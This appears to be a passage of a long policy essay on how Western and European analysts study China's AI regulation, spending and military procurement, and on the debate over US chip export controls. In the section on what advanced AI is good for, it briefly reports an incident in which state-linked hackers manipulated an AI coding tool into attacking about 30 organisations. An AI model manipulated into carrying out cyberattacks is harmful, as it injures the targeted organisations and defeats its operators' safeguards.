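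This advice is milder than much of Washington's, but it has a drawback that the guide does not discuss at length. The more business Europe does with China in AI, the harder it becomes to keep American restrictions from affecting that business. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has already limited exports to China by ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. The guide also wrongly credits China's deepfake rules with protecting delivery drivers, a provision that belongs to the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms.

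Leiden's researchers can still travel to China. In July 2025 the centre's director, Florian Schneider (2025), reported in *The Future of Digital China* on a conference at Peking University and a tour of the online retailer JD.com. He found that participants often compared American and Chinese regulation, but discussed AI's harms to workers and the environment more over lunch than in their papers. Such visits are useful, but the hosts decide what visitors see. At JD.com, the group watched a promotional video and heard the company's marketing plans.

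### A free-for-all or a plan?

Recent European work has re-examined the belief, which Ding disputed in 2018, that China's AI effort follows a single central plan. In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that companies had filed with Chinese regulators by November 2025. She found something closer to a free-for-all than a government-backed sprint towards AGI. The filings are good evidence, since companies must register a public service before launching it. But the register counts a minor chatbot the same as a leading laboratory's best model, and it leaves out anything that companies or the army don't release to the public. Three or four laboratories could therefore be sprinting towards AGI without much effect on the overall pattern in the records.

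*China, science and technology* (2025), by the Council on Geostrategy, a London think tank with hawkish views on China, starts from the Communist Party's internal documents and Xi's speeches. It concludes that Xi sees dominance in new technologies as the main way to supplant the United States. The two studies give very different impressions of China, but their findings are compatible, because Party leaders can want dominance while most Chinese companies want customers.

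Other researchers focus more on the rules than on the contest. Ma and Chan (2026), in *Has China solved AI governance?*, ask whether any government can keep up with technology that changes faster than its regulations. Roberts, Ibrahim and Zhu (2026) also discuss the rules in *Tensions and contradictions in China's approach to AI governance*, published in an academic handbook.

Europe's dependence on Chinese AI is a newer concern, and for many European officials it is now a more practical question than who reaches AGI first. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* covers the spread of Chinese models abroad. In the first half of 2025, 39 per cent of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on Alibaba's Qwen family. In a survey of 292 European AI users, 87 per cent were willing to use Chinese language models, though the sample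 was small and people who are willing to use a model may not do so.

### Smaller, more public and further from the decisions

MERICS's entire budget, which covers all its work on China, is less than a third of the roughly $15 million a year that CSET received for emerging technology. Most other European groups are far smaller. Prague counts as a hub with 12 China specialists in its think tanks. Among the eleven countries in MERICS's *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China* (2026), only Germany and Sweden have more. These specialists cover all of China policy, and few can work on AI full time.

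Funding also differs. CSET and IAPS grew on grants from Open Philanthropy, while European governments both fund and read much of the research done in Europe. MERICS gives priority to European funding and refuses money from anti-democratic sources. The connection is closer still in the Netherlands. The Foreign Ministry funds the China Knowledge Network, which has more than two hundred academics and experts as members, and all the Dutch ministries jointly decide its programme, according to LeidenAsiaCentre's *China Knowledge Network*. This probably makes the research more useful to officials, but it also makes researchers less likely to spend two years on a question no ministry has thought to ask, something CSET's early funding allowed.

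European researchers write more about dependence, standards and trade than American researchers do, partly because they have a different audience. An American analyst who writes about chip exports is addressing the government that sets the rules, while European officials more often have to decide how to respond to choices made in Washington and Beijing.

### What governments have done with it

Governments have paid for specific work on the subject, which is the clearest evidence of official use. Britain's science ministry bought training from MERICS on China's technological capabilities, and its Foreign Office commissioned the study of AI's effects on Chinese society. Germany's research ministry has paid for continuous monitoring of Chinese AI. MERICS staff also meet members of the Bundestag and officials from the chancellery and ministries, and sometimes write expert opinions for parliamentary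 hearings. But the institute's rules forbid lobbying on specific legislation, so its register entries list no law it tried to change.

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee published evidence from the Oxford China Policy Lab on the British government's weak knowledge of China, the University of Oxford announced. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later published a submission by Blomquist and her colleague Sam Hogg on Britain's influence in AI, according to the lab's *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*. The lab also says it briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders in a year. Singer's Oxford profile lists written evidence for the Integrated Review, the government's review of foreign and defence policy.

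This is modest evidence of influence, because Commons committees routinely publish the submissions they accept, and a briefing shows only that somebody attended. An invitation to testify in person is stronger evidence. Grzegorz Stec of MERICS appeared before the Business and Trade Committee in May 2026, but to discuss Chinese economic coercion, as summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026).

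The Dutch government's database of official publications includes a China Knowledge Network study, *Dutch collaboration with PhD students sponsored by the China Scholarship Council* (d'Hooghe and Martin, 2024), but the study concerns doctoral students. The only EU record is the Commission's grant to MERICS, which paid for general knowledge of Chinese society, politics, economics and foreign policy. None of the British, German, Dutch or EU records shows that the research changed an AI policy.

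## How analysts find out what China is doing

Analysts in Washington, Oxford and Berlin mostly rely on the same kinds of evidence. They translate official texts, trace rules back to the people who first proposed them, count contracts and grants in public records, and interview Chinese engineers and officials when they can. Contract records can show who sells software to the Chinese army but not whether the software works. An engineer may know that, but not what the Politburo wants. Analysts sometimes disagree because they use different evidence, though specialists can also disagree about the same page of text.

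### Translating documents and judging their rank

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI at which Xi Jinping spoke. The fullest public account is a report by the state news agency Xinhua. According to the introductory note to CSIS's translation of the report, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, an outside expert leads the discussion at such sessions, and the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important. CSET also translated the report, as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and Xinhua issued its own English version.

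English accounts differ even on the topic of the session. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) described it as the "development and regulation" of AI, while the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote "development and governance". Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called the session a "development and safety meeting". Xi also endorsed a way of organising national research. CSET translated the Chinese phrase for it as a "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", which suggests an administrative reform, while Loke translated the same phrase as the "new whole-of-nation" approach, which suggests mobilisation.

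Analysts also have to judge how much authority a text has, so Sheehan lists the issuing body of each document in his 2023 table of Chinese AI policies. Newspapers differ in authority too, and criticism in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, can be an early warning of regulation. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how the newspaper attacked the news app Toutiao. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance, Toutiao's parent company, said the app needed no editor-in-chief. The newspaper rebutted him that month and ran three critical articles on consecutive days the following September. In April 2018 the CAC, the internet regulator, had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and national rules on recommendation algorithms followed in 2021.

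The opposite mistake is to treat a popular commentator as the voice of the state. When the United States published its National Security Strategy in December 2025, Chinese experts responded within hours. In *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals About China’s Foreign-Policy Expert*, Li (2026) describes analysts competing for attention by making surprising claims and comparing Trump to a chief executive restructuring a company. Some had language models write their first drafts. Authors who stand out gain official citations, invitations to closed seminars and heavy traffic on WeChat. Li relies on his own observation of one episode in foreign policy, but experts on AI work under similar incentives. One safeguard is to state a text's status in the headline, as DigiChina did in 2023 when it labelled a draft AI law by Chinese scholars an "expert proposal".

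Translation is also selective, so officials who read only English see the documents that a few translators thought important. Three English versions of Xi's session exist, but CSET did not publish its translation of a July 2024 government guideline on how China should write its AI standards until October 2025, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot*.

### *Anquan* as safety or security

In 2018 and again in 2025, Xi called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, using the same three words in Chinese. DigiChina translated *anquan* as "secure" in 2018, but most of its contributors and CSET preferred "safe" in 2025. A reader comparing the English texts would see a shift from security to safety that is not in the Chinese.

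More serious errors occur when an English word brings in foreign assumptions. CSET translated a draft national standard under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET's introduction explains that the draft is mainly meant to stop AI from producing content the Party objects to, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Readers used to American AI policy might expect a standard with that title to deal with accidents or with AI that helps people make bombs. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one.

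But *anquan* does not always mean censorship. Sheehan thinks a committee founded in September 2023 by an alliance of Chinese AI companies and institutes uses the word for both safety and security. Word order can also mislead. Singer and colleagues give both the English and Chinese names of CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and only the English one puts "safety" before "development".

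Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the difference. They collected official AI texts from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which terms appeared close together. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had more connections than any other term and was most closely associated with "stability". "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the European Union's texts and with "robustness" in the American ones. The comparison is slightly unfair, since *anquan* covers both safety and security and will naturally have more connections than a word for one of them. The European texts also include a law on certifying products, while the Chinese ones include rules on labelling online content, so the choice of documents probably explains part of the contrast. The harms a document lists and the tests it requires are a better guide to what *anquan* means in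 it.

### Eight specialists read one speech

In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo session, published in May 2025, eight specialists interpreted the same Xinhua report.

- Loke concluded that Beijing expects to win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, not by racing to AGI.
- Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society, emphasised Xi's call to master advanced chips and basic software. He took it as a reply to American controls and wrote, "game on for AI supremacy".
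- Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The report mentioned neither large language models nor AGI, and the invited expert, Zheng Nanning, belonged to an older school of research on computer vision.
- Johanna Costigan, of the Paulson Institute, focused on Xi's phrase "paradigm shift". She thought officials would tacitly support AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safeguards.
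- Scott Singer saw Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI risks so far, in the words "unprecedented risks and challenges", and expected new regulation soon.
- Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, both affiliated with Concordia AI, agreed that "unprecedented" was new, but thought that Xi had amplified existing policy without changing its direction.
- Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, saw a government responding to economic and technological pressures that others face too.

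Several of these readings are compatible, because a government can want better chips and wider adoption while worrying about accidents. The analysts disagree most sharply over AGI, which the report does not mention. Loke inferred that Beijing was not pursuing it, while Costigan inferred that Beijing would accept it. The omission is weak evidence for either conclusion because the report is a short official summary, and Toner acknowledged that the leadership might not want to discuss newer developments in front of outsiders.

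Wagner and Zhou made the most careful case, comparing Xi's phrases with earlier documents. They found similar plans for monitoring and emergency response in ethics guidelines from 2021 and an emergency plan from February 2025. They also pointed out that Xi named no specific danger, so his warning might concern loss of control over AI or only the usual worries about content and privacy. ChinaTalk looked at the timing of the session and considered DeepSeek's success the obvious explanation.

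A think tank report usually gives one interpretation, so a forum like this helps officials who would otherwise not know that specialists disagree. DigiChina held another *Forum* in 2026, on Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

### Tracing a rule back to its origins

Sheehan calls his method "reverse engineering". He breaks a finished regulation into terms and requirements, then looks for where they appeared earlier in state media, scholarship, company reports and drafts. He sorts the influences into four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, public debate among experts and companies, and the bureaucracies that write the text. Ideas often move back and forth between these layers.

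The 2022 rules on synthetic media are an example of how this works. Their key term, "deep synthesis", only entered Chinese discussion of AI in 2020, so Sheehan had to search for the older word "deepfakes". He found that in February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro had put the actress Yang Mi's face on another actress in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread widely, and its maker removed it and apologised within two days. That April, a subcommittee of the legislature proposed a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness, after "some ministries" had raised the problem.

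That August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and critics warned about privacy and misinformation. In November the CAC and two other bodies banned the use of deep learning to create fake news and required labels on fabricated audio and video. Sheehan thinks the regulators were responding hastily to Zao, which would explain why the rules were so vague. The CAC had meanwhile asked an industry alliance led by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, to study the technology. The alliance collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes. In December 2020 the Central Committee listed deepfakes among many problems that new laws and rules should address.

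Tencent owns games, streaming services and a film studio, all of which could profit from AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific label for the whole technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the new term before the report. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of its draft rules.

This sequence makes Tencent's influence likely, but Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked it up after it became common. The campaign may also have backfired, because Tencent's report promoted many uses of synthetic media besides face-swapping, and the final rules covered a similarly wide range, including AI-generated text.

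Investigative journalism influenced the companion rules on recommendation algorithms, and the evidence for that is stronger. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that food-delivery apps set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights, sometimes with fatal results. Its article relied heavily on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying the riders. The rules later required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The timing alone would only have suggested a link, but advisers who had helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and the public anger it caused had led to this provision.

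Comparing a regulation's draft with its final version can also help analysts infer which agencies shaped it. The CAC issued the draft algorithm rules alone, but the market regulator co-signed the final version, which had a new clause against using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan reasonably concludes that the market regulator probably asked for the clause.

The method is biased because it starts with rules that exist. Analysts who use it find campaigns that succeeded and can easily miss those that failed, so the deep synthesis case does not show how often Tencent gets what it wants. The method is also better for explaining rules than for predicting them. In 2023 Sheehan thought China would probably release a national AI law in the years ahead, but it still has none. The method does help analysts decide whom to watch. For example, Shi Lin, who led the alliance's early work on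 deepfakes, also became head of its new committee on AI safety and security.

### Counting military contracts

Analysts can use public records to check official ambitions against what organisations buy and sell. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. After a keyword search, the CSET researchers used language models to sort the notices and extract winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand.

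1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. The researchers studied the 338 that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts towards their parent companies where they could. They divided the 338 into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

Eleven of the fifteen biggest contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state electronics group CETC won 90. But 243 of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors, which together won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies. Few of the vendors or research institutions were under American sanctions,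 so measures aimed at the well-known defence companies would miss many of the army's suppliers.

"Nontraditional" vendors may still have ties to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with state links, and iFlytek executives were among its later owners. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

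The notices also leave out secret contracts. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, a tiny fraction of the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The notices are therefore better evidence of who supplies the army than of how much AI it buys. McFaul and colleagues report that the number of notices rose by 16 per cent from May–December 2023 to the same months of 2024, but their counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give a rise of 20 per cent. The army may have bought more or published a larger share of what it bought.

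The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes CSET's later work on purchase requests, which cover drone swarms, deepfake tools and autonomous decision-making. These requests show what officers want but not what soldiers can already use. Patents and scientific papers have a similar weakness. McFaul and colleagues reasonably cite one institute's patents on drone clustering and air combat to show what it works on, but the patents don't prove that the drones perform well.

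### Estimating what the state spends

Spending is harder to measure because China's published budgets do not list AI separately. In July 2018 the US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method or say that her estimate covered government research, but commentators soon compared it with American research budgets.

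*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), written for CSET, estimates the Chinese government's spending on AI research from the finance ministry's accounts for 2018. It multiplies each type of research spending by the share that seemed to go to AI.

| Research spending in 2018 | Total | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
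| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military research | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All AI research | – | – | $2.0–8.4 billion |

For applied research, the analysts read the descriptions of 594 projects in government funding calls. Only 22 qualified as AI under a strict definition, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. A looser definition, which included robotics and "smart" systems, raised the number to 85. The choice between these definitions accounts for more than half of the gap between the low and high totals.

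The military figures are even weaker. The finance ministry did not explain $44.8 billion of its spending on science and technology. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it might be military and that about 60 per cent went to research. Even their low military figure depends on that assumption, so it is not a minimum.

They had only low to moderate confidence that China had spent "a few billion dollars", but moderate to high confidence that it had not spent tens of billions. The second conclusion is convincing, because even the generous assumptions give a total far below $70 billion. They left out state-backed investment funds, which buy stakes in companies and might have put another $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses that year, but adding these would not change the conclusion.

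Large announcements made Chinese spending look higher than it was. Colvin, Babou and colleagues warned in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (2019) that it was unclear how much of the announced money had been spent. Acharya and Arnold later cited reports that the state-backed funds had raised at most a third of what they had announced. The $5 billion for Tianjin's AI fund, which Ding mentioned in 2018, was also an announced figure.

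The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* noted that CSET's new estimate weakened a common argument for more American spending. A month earlier, a US government commission led by Eric Schmidt had said that China was investing more in AI than the United States. CSET's estimate put Chinese public spending on AI research at about the level the American government planned for 2020. The estimate covers only 2018, so it is no guide to what China spends now.

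### Interviews and visits

Interviews can reveal motives and working habits that official documents leave out. In *Topology of "China AI"*, the writer Afra Wang interviews "H", an engineer who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. They met in Shenzhen while she was touring with American technology writers, and later talked by phone for three hours. H described Chinese AI as seven overlapping circles, including universities, big companies, start-ups with their investors, and DeepSeek as a circle of its own. He thought Americans underestimated China's huge supply of trained engineers and were too quick to attribute Chinese advances to theft.

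Wang withholds H's name and employer, so readers cannot check his position, and she acknowledges the limits of relying on one person. H is unusually easy for an American to talk to. He debates on the English-language forum LessWrong and uses English at work, and his colleagues who don't may see things differently. Sheehan's interviews with drafting advisers are stronger evidence, because he asked people about events they had taken part in and could compare their answers with the published rules.

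### Losing access

Some of these sources have become harder to use. In March 2023 the CAC told Chinese data providers to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. CNKI, China's main academic database, cut foreign users off from theses, conference papers and census data. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that the company database Qichacha had begun to require a Chinese phone number.

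In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal's Lingling Wei, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reported that American think tank research had alarmed senior officials in Beijing and contributed to restrictions on foreign access to Chinese data. According to Bloomberg, one of the reports was CSET's *Silicon Twist*, which used thousands of purchasing records to study the PLA's access to American-designed AI chips and suggested ways to cut that access off. Officials were also concerned about work from CNAS. CSET's spokeswoman said the centre did not know what had caused the restrictions. The reports were probably not the only reason, since China had already begun to enforce security reviews of major data exports in September 2022.

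CNAS's head of research argued in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that the restrictions made both countries less safe. Tessa Baker of CSET warned that analysts would rely more on hearsay and overestimate China's abilities. The spending estimates support her concern, because only the finance ministry's published accounts showed how misleading the $70 billion figure was.

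Some researchers got around the restrictions by connecting through Chinese internet addresses or buying the data from sellers on the shopping site Taobao, and CSET still collected military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. But China also widened its anti-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, without defining the term. Victor Shih of the University of California, San Diego, told The China Project that even using public information could now break the law. In the spring of 2023 the authorities detained five employees of the American investigations firm Mintz Group and questioned staff at the consultancy Bain. Taylor Loeb, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, considered the decline of research inside China a bigger problem than the loss of databases.

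AI translation makes up for part of this loss. Anyone can now get a usable English version of a Chinese regulation in minutes, and a small team can sort thousands of contract notices. But translation does not restore access to closed databases or replace an adviser's explanation of why a clause changed. A fluent translation can also hide a text's rank and the fact that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Wang found that AI transcription was not enough even for one interview, and spent hours editing and researching to preserve what H meant.

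## The view that China's access to AI chips should be restricted

Supporters of chip restrictions believe that the countries with the most advanced AI will gain military and economic power. They see computing power as the ingredient of AI that the United States can most easily withhold, and they assume that the Chinese army can use whatever Chinese companies can buy. They argue that limiting China's supply of chips keeps the United States ahead, and many now add that this lead would give American developers time to make AI safe. Supporters disagree about how much to withhold, and some of their sharpest critics would withhold only a little less.

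The most prominent recent advocates work at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, though the core of the argument is older than the company. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in Joe Biden's White House, now runs Anthropic's national security policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written several essays on the subject. Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has the opposite interest because it loses sales under the same rules.

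### What advanced AI would be good for

Khan and Flynn made an early version of this argument in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Brookings, 2020). They argued that the best chips run surveillance tools and the supercomputers used to design hypersonic missiles and nuclear warheads. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, Chhabra said that weapons design had been the easiest argument for people to understand when the 2022 controls began. But he conceded that weapons design is done on too small a scale for export controls to affect it much. His own case depends on general-purpose AI, and his main example is hacking.

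In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 about an attack that Anthropic had detected that September. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had manipulated its coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it. Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could become a lead in those fields too.

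The same paper is concerned with repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. Amodei put it more bluntly in his January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026): "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks this claim has been asserted more than demonstrated. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he asked how a slightly better model turns into military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and logistics should count for so little. Chhabra had already accepted part of this argument. He told the senators that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's and that it can build over 200 times as many ships. He concluded that China may be better placed to exploit powerful AI,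 and urged the United States to prepare its own industry to overtake China's as the technology arrives. On this account, better models are only one advantage among several. The claim that AI brings power is most convincing for hacking, because hacking doesn't depend on heavy industry.

According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a roundup of the centre's research, Daniel Remler's report *Red Lines* argues that policymakers should measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI systems instead of asking who is ahead. A Chinese model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if an American model is better. This argument supports restrictions whether or not there is a race, but it also means that a lead protects Americans less than Chhabra hopes.

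### Chips as the scarce ingredient

An AI developer needs electricity, skilled people and chips. According to Chhabra, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. It trails seriously only in chips. He estimated that the best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that perhaps a hundred times as many chips were made for American companies as for Chinese ones. He called chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Washington has no means of limiting China's electricity supply or its number of engineers.

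Khan and Flynn had explained why control was possible. In 2020 a factory for the most advanced chips cost more than $10 billion, and manufacturing tools could account for 80 per cent of that. Three countries, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, held over 90 per cent of the market for these tools, while China produced about 2 per cent. Only ASML made the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. If the three countries refused to sell, China's existing machines would gradually wear out. Khan and Flynn calculated that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. This projection assumes that China could not build the missing tools itself, which critics of the controls dispute.

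Khan and Flynn proposed withholding chipmaking tools from China but continuing to sell it finished chips for peaceful commercial use, because they feared that a ban on chip sales would drive Chinese buyers to Chinese factories. Their approach would keep China dependent on imports, so democracies could refuse chips to its army and surveillance agencies. CSET also recommended keeping China dependent on imported chips, through a mixture of "protect" and "promote" policies.

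In October 2022 the United States went further and restricted the chips as well. Gregory Allen explained the logic in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. A month earlier, when only the limits on Nvidia and its rival AMD were public, critics had objected that Chinese chip designers would now get the customers and money they needed to catch up. Allen thought their reasoning sound, but said that they had seen only part of the policy. The full controls had four elements:

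- Chinese buyers could no longer get the best AI chips.
- Chinese designers working on replacements would lose access to American design software, and foreign factories could not make high-end AI chips for them.
- Chinese factories could not buy the American tools they would need to make advanced chips at home.
- Chinese toolmakers could not buy American parts for building tools of their own.

Each restriction therefore closes a way around the one before it. This makes the policy more coherent than a ban on chips alone, but also harder to carry out, because if enough tools or parts reached China, the problem the critics described would return. Allen himself warned that the measures were "fundamentally unilateral" and needed the help of Europe, Japan and South Korea.

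More recent work treats limits on chipmaking tools as the most important. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS want to restrict both chips and tools, arguing that limits on chips affect what China can acquire today, while limits on tools affect what it can produce for years. Chhabra agrees, and calls tools America's most durable leverage. Smugglers can move finished chips and companies can stockpile them, but China would find it exceptionally hard to copy a full set of tools.

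### If China makes its own

The most common objection is that restrictions speed up the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in May 2025. Chinese chipmakers now have a stronger reason to replace American suppliers and fewer foreign rivals at home. Their chips only have to be good enough and cheap enough for Chinese customers, and the government is willing to fund the attempt. Its latest chip fund, set up in 2024, holds 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion.

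The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, replies in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the American chip controls. Beijing launched its national chip fund in 2014 and its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, a year later, while the controls only began to take shape after 2019. ITIF's own figures include the 2014 fund. But this timing doesn't settle whether the controls sped up the drive after 2022, an effect Khan and Flynn expected from a ban on chips.

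Chhabra's answer is better because he accepts that there is "next to no likelihood" of halting China's progress towards self-sufficiency, as he told ChinaTalk. He sees the same pattern across Chinese industrial policy, with companies buying a technology until they can make it, then pushing out the foreign supplier and going after its customers abroad. If so, selling more chips would not keep China dependent either. Matthew Pottinger, an official in the first Trump White House, found the same aim in a 2020 speech by Xi Jinping. Xi called for tightening other countries' dependence on Chinese production, which he presented as a defence against foreigners who might cut off supplies.

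Chhabra is concerned with the period before China succeeds. He expected AI to reach "transformative capabilities" within about three years, and argued that even a 60 or 70 per cent chance of this would justify the costs of keeping China behind. Paul Triolo uses timing to argue against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. He notes that some supporters now admit the controls might take a decade to produce a clear advantage, and argues that by then China will have made much better chips of its own. The case for the controls is therefore narrow, because they have to take effect before the decisive advances in AI, and those advances have to come before China can replace the chips it has lost access to. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly over twenty years should find ITIF more persuasive than Chhabra.

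ITIF also worries about American companies, because chip designers pay for each new generation with sales of the last, and the American market alone is too small to support them. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion when Washington blocked the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Khan and Flynn expected toolmakers to lose little in the long run, since the world would want the same number of chips wherever the factories stood. They quoted ASML's chief executive, who said that a machine he could not ship to one customer would go to another. FDD points to Nvidia's stock market value, then about $4 trillion. A company of that size can afford the loss, but the loss may still be harmful. ITIF's objection is strongest when chips are plentiful, because in a shortage almost any chip that China cannot buy will be sold to someone else.

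Chinese engineers may also learn to do more with less computing power, and DeepSeek's success persuaded ITIF that they can. Anthropic replies that better methods multiply the value of computing power but cannot replace it, and that developers need many chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. This is plausible for methods a company discovers itself but less convincing for methods it can copy, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do copy, by training their models on the outputs of American ones. They also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Chhabra and Anthropic therefore want limits on remote computing and on access to American models as well. The argument for restrictions began with a few factory machines and now covers much of the AI industry, and each extension adds to the costs that ITIF describes.

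### Civilian companies and the army

Allen's report for CSIS concludes that the only realistic way to keep high-end AI chips from China's army is to stop selling them to anyone in China. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the army the best commercial technology. Allen thinks that the United States has already tried to separate Chinese military customers from civilian ones and failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres, including China's National University of Defense Technology. The university got the banned processors through shell companies and used them to build some of the world's best supercomputers.

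Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after the Alibaba founder Jack Ma disappeared from public view. The large companies already sell cloud and cybersecurity services to security agencies, so he sees no reason why they would leave AI out. In his Senate testimony, he also cited Chinese national security laws that can compel companies to share data and cooperate with the army and intelligence services.

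Triolo considers this a misreading of Chinese business. In The Cairo Review he writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with "little or no links" to the military. He also doubts that any military-linked company would send sensitive data to a cloud service abroad, which weakens the case for policing foreign data centres.

He may be right about the companies' intentions, but supporters of controls need only show that the army can obtain the companies' finished products. The contract notices that CSET studied show the army buying AI from hundreds of private vendors, and Anthropic says that the army has acquired DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Triolo's point about the cloud is sound for running military software but less so for training, because a company could train a general model abroad without any secret data and bring the finished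 files home.

Most of the chips would still be used for ordinary work. Jordan Schneider suggested to Chhabra that perhaps 0.5 to 2 per cent of them go directly into nuclear modelling or similar tasks. Chhabra replied that some "collateral impact" was unavoidable when the buyer was preparing for military operations against the United States. Triolo complains that the policy's designers rarely mention what China would lose in medicine or climate science. The disagreement is about how much harm to civilians is acceptable to slow China's military, which more facts would not settle. Supporters of controls seldom say how much they would accept.

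### How much to withhold

The camp divides over how far the controls should go and what a lead is for.

| Aim | What to withhold | Argued by |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from the army and surveillance agencies | Chipmaking tools; chips for those users only | Khan and Flynn |
| Keep the largest possible lead | Tools, parts and servicing; all chips close to the best; remote access to chips and models | Chhabra |
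| Use a lead to slow down safely | Powerful chips and tools; remote access to chips abroad | Amodei |

ITIF criticises the controls harshly, but its position is close to Khan and Flynn's. It would bar sales to the Chinese military and keep the allied limits on the most advanced tools, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". An earlier paper, ITIF (2020), advised the United States against acting alone and said that controls should end once it is no longer the only supplier. Allen's account of the Xeon processors illustrates a problem with this limited approach. A rule against military use works only if sellers know who the final user is, and shell companies are set up to hide that information.

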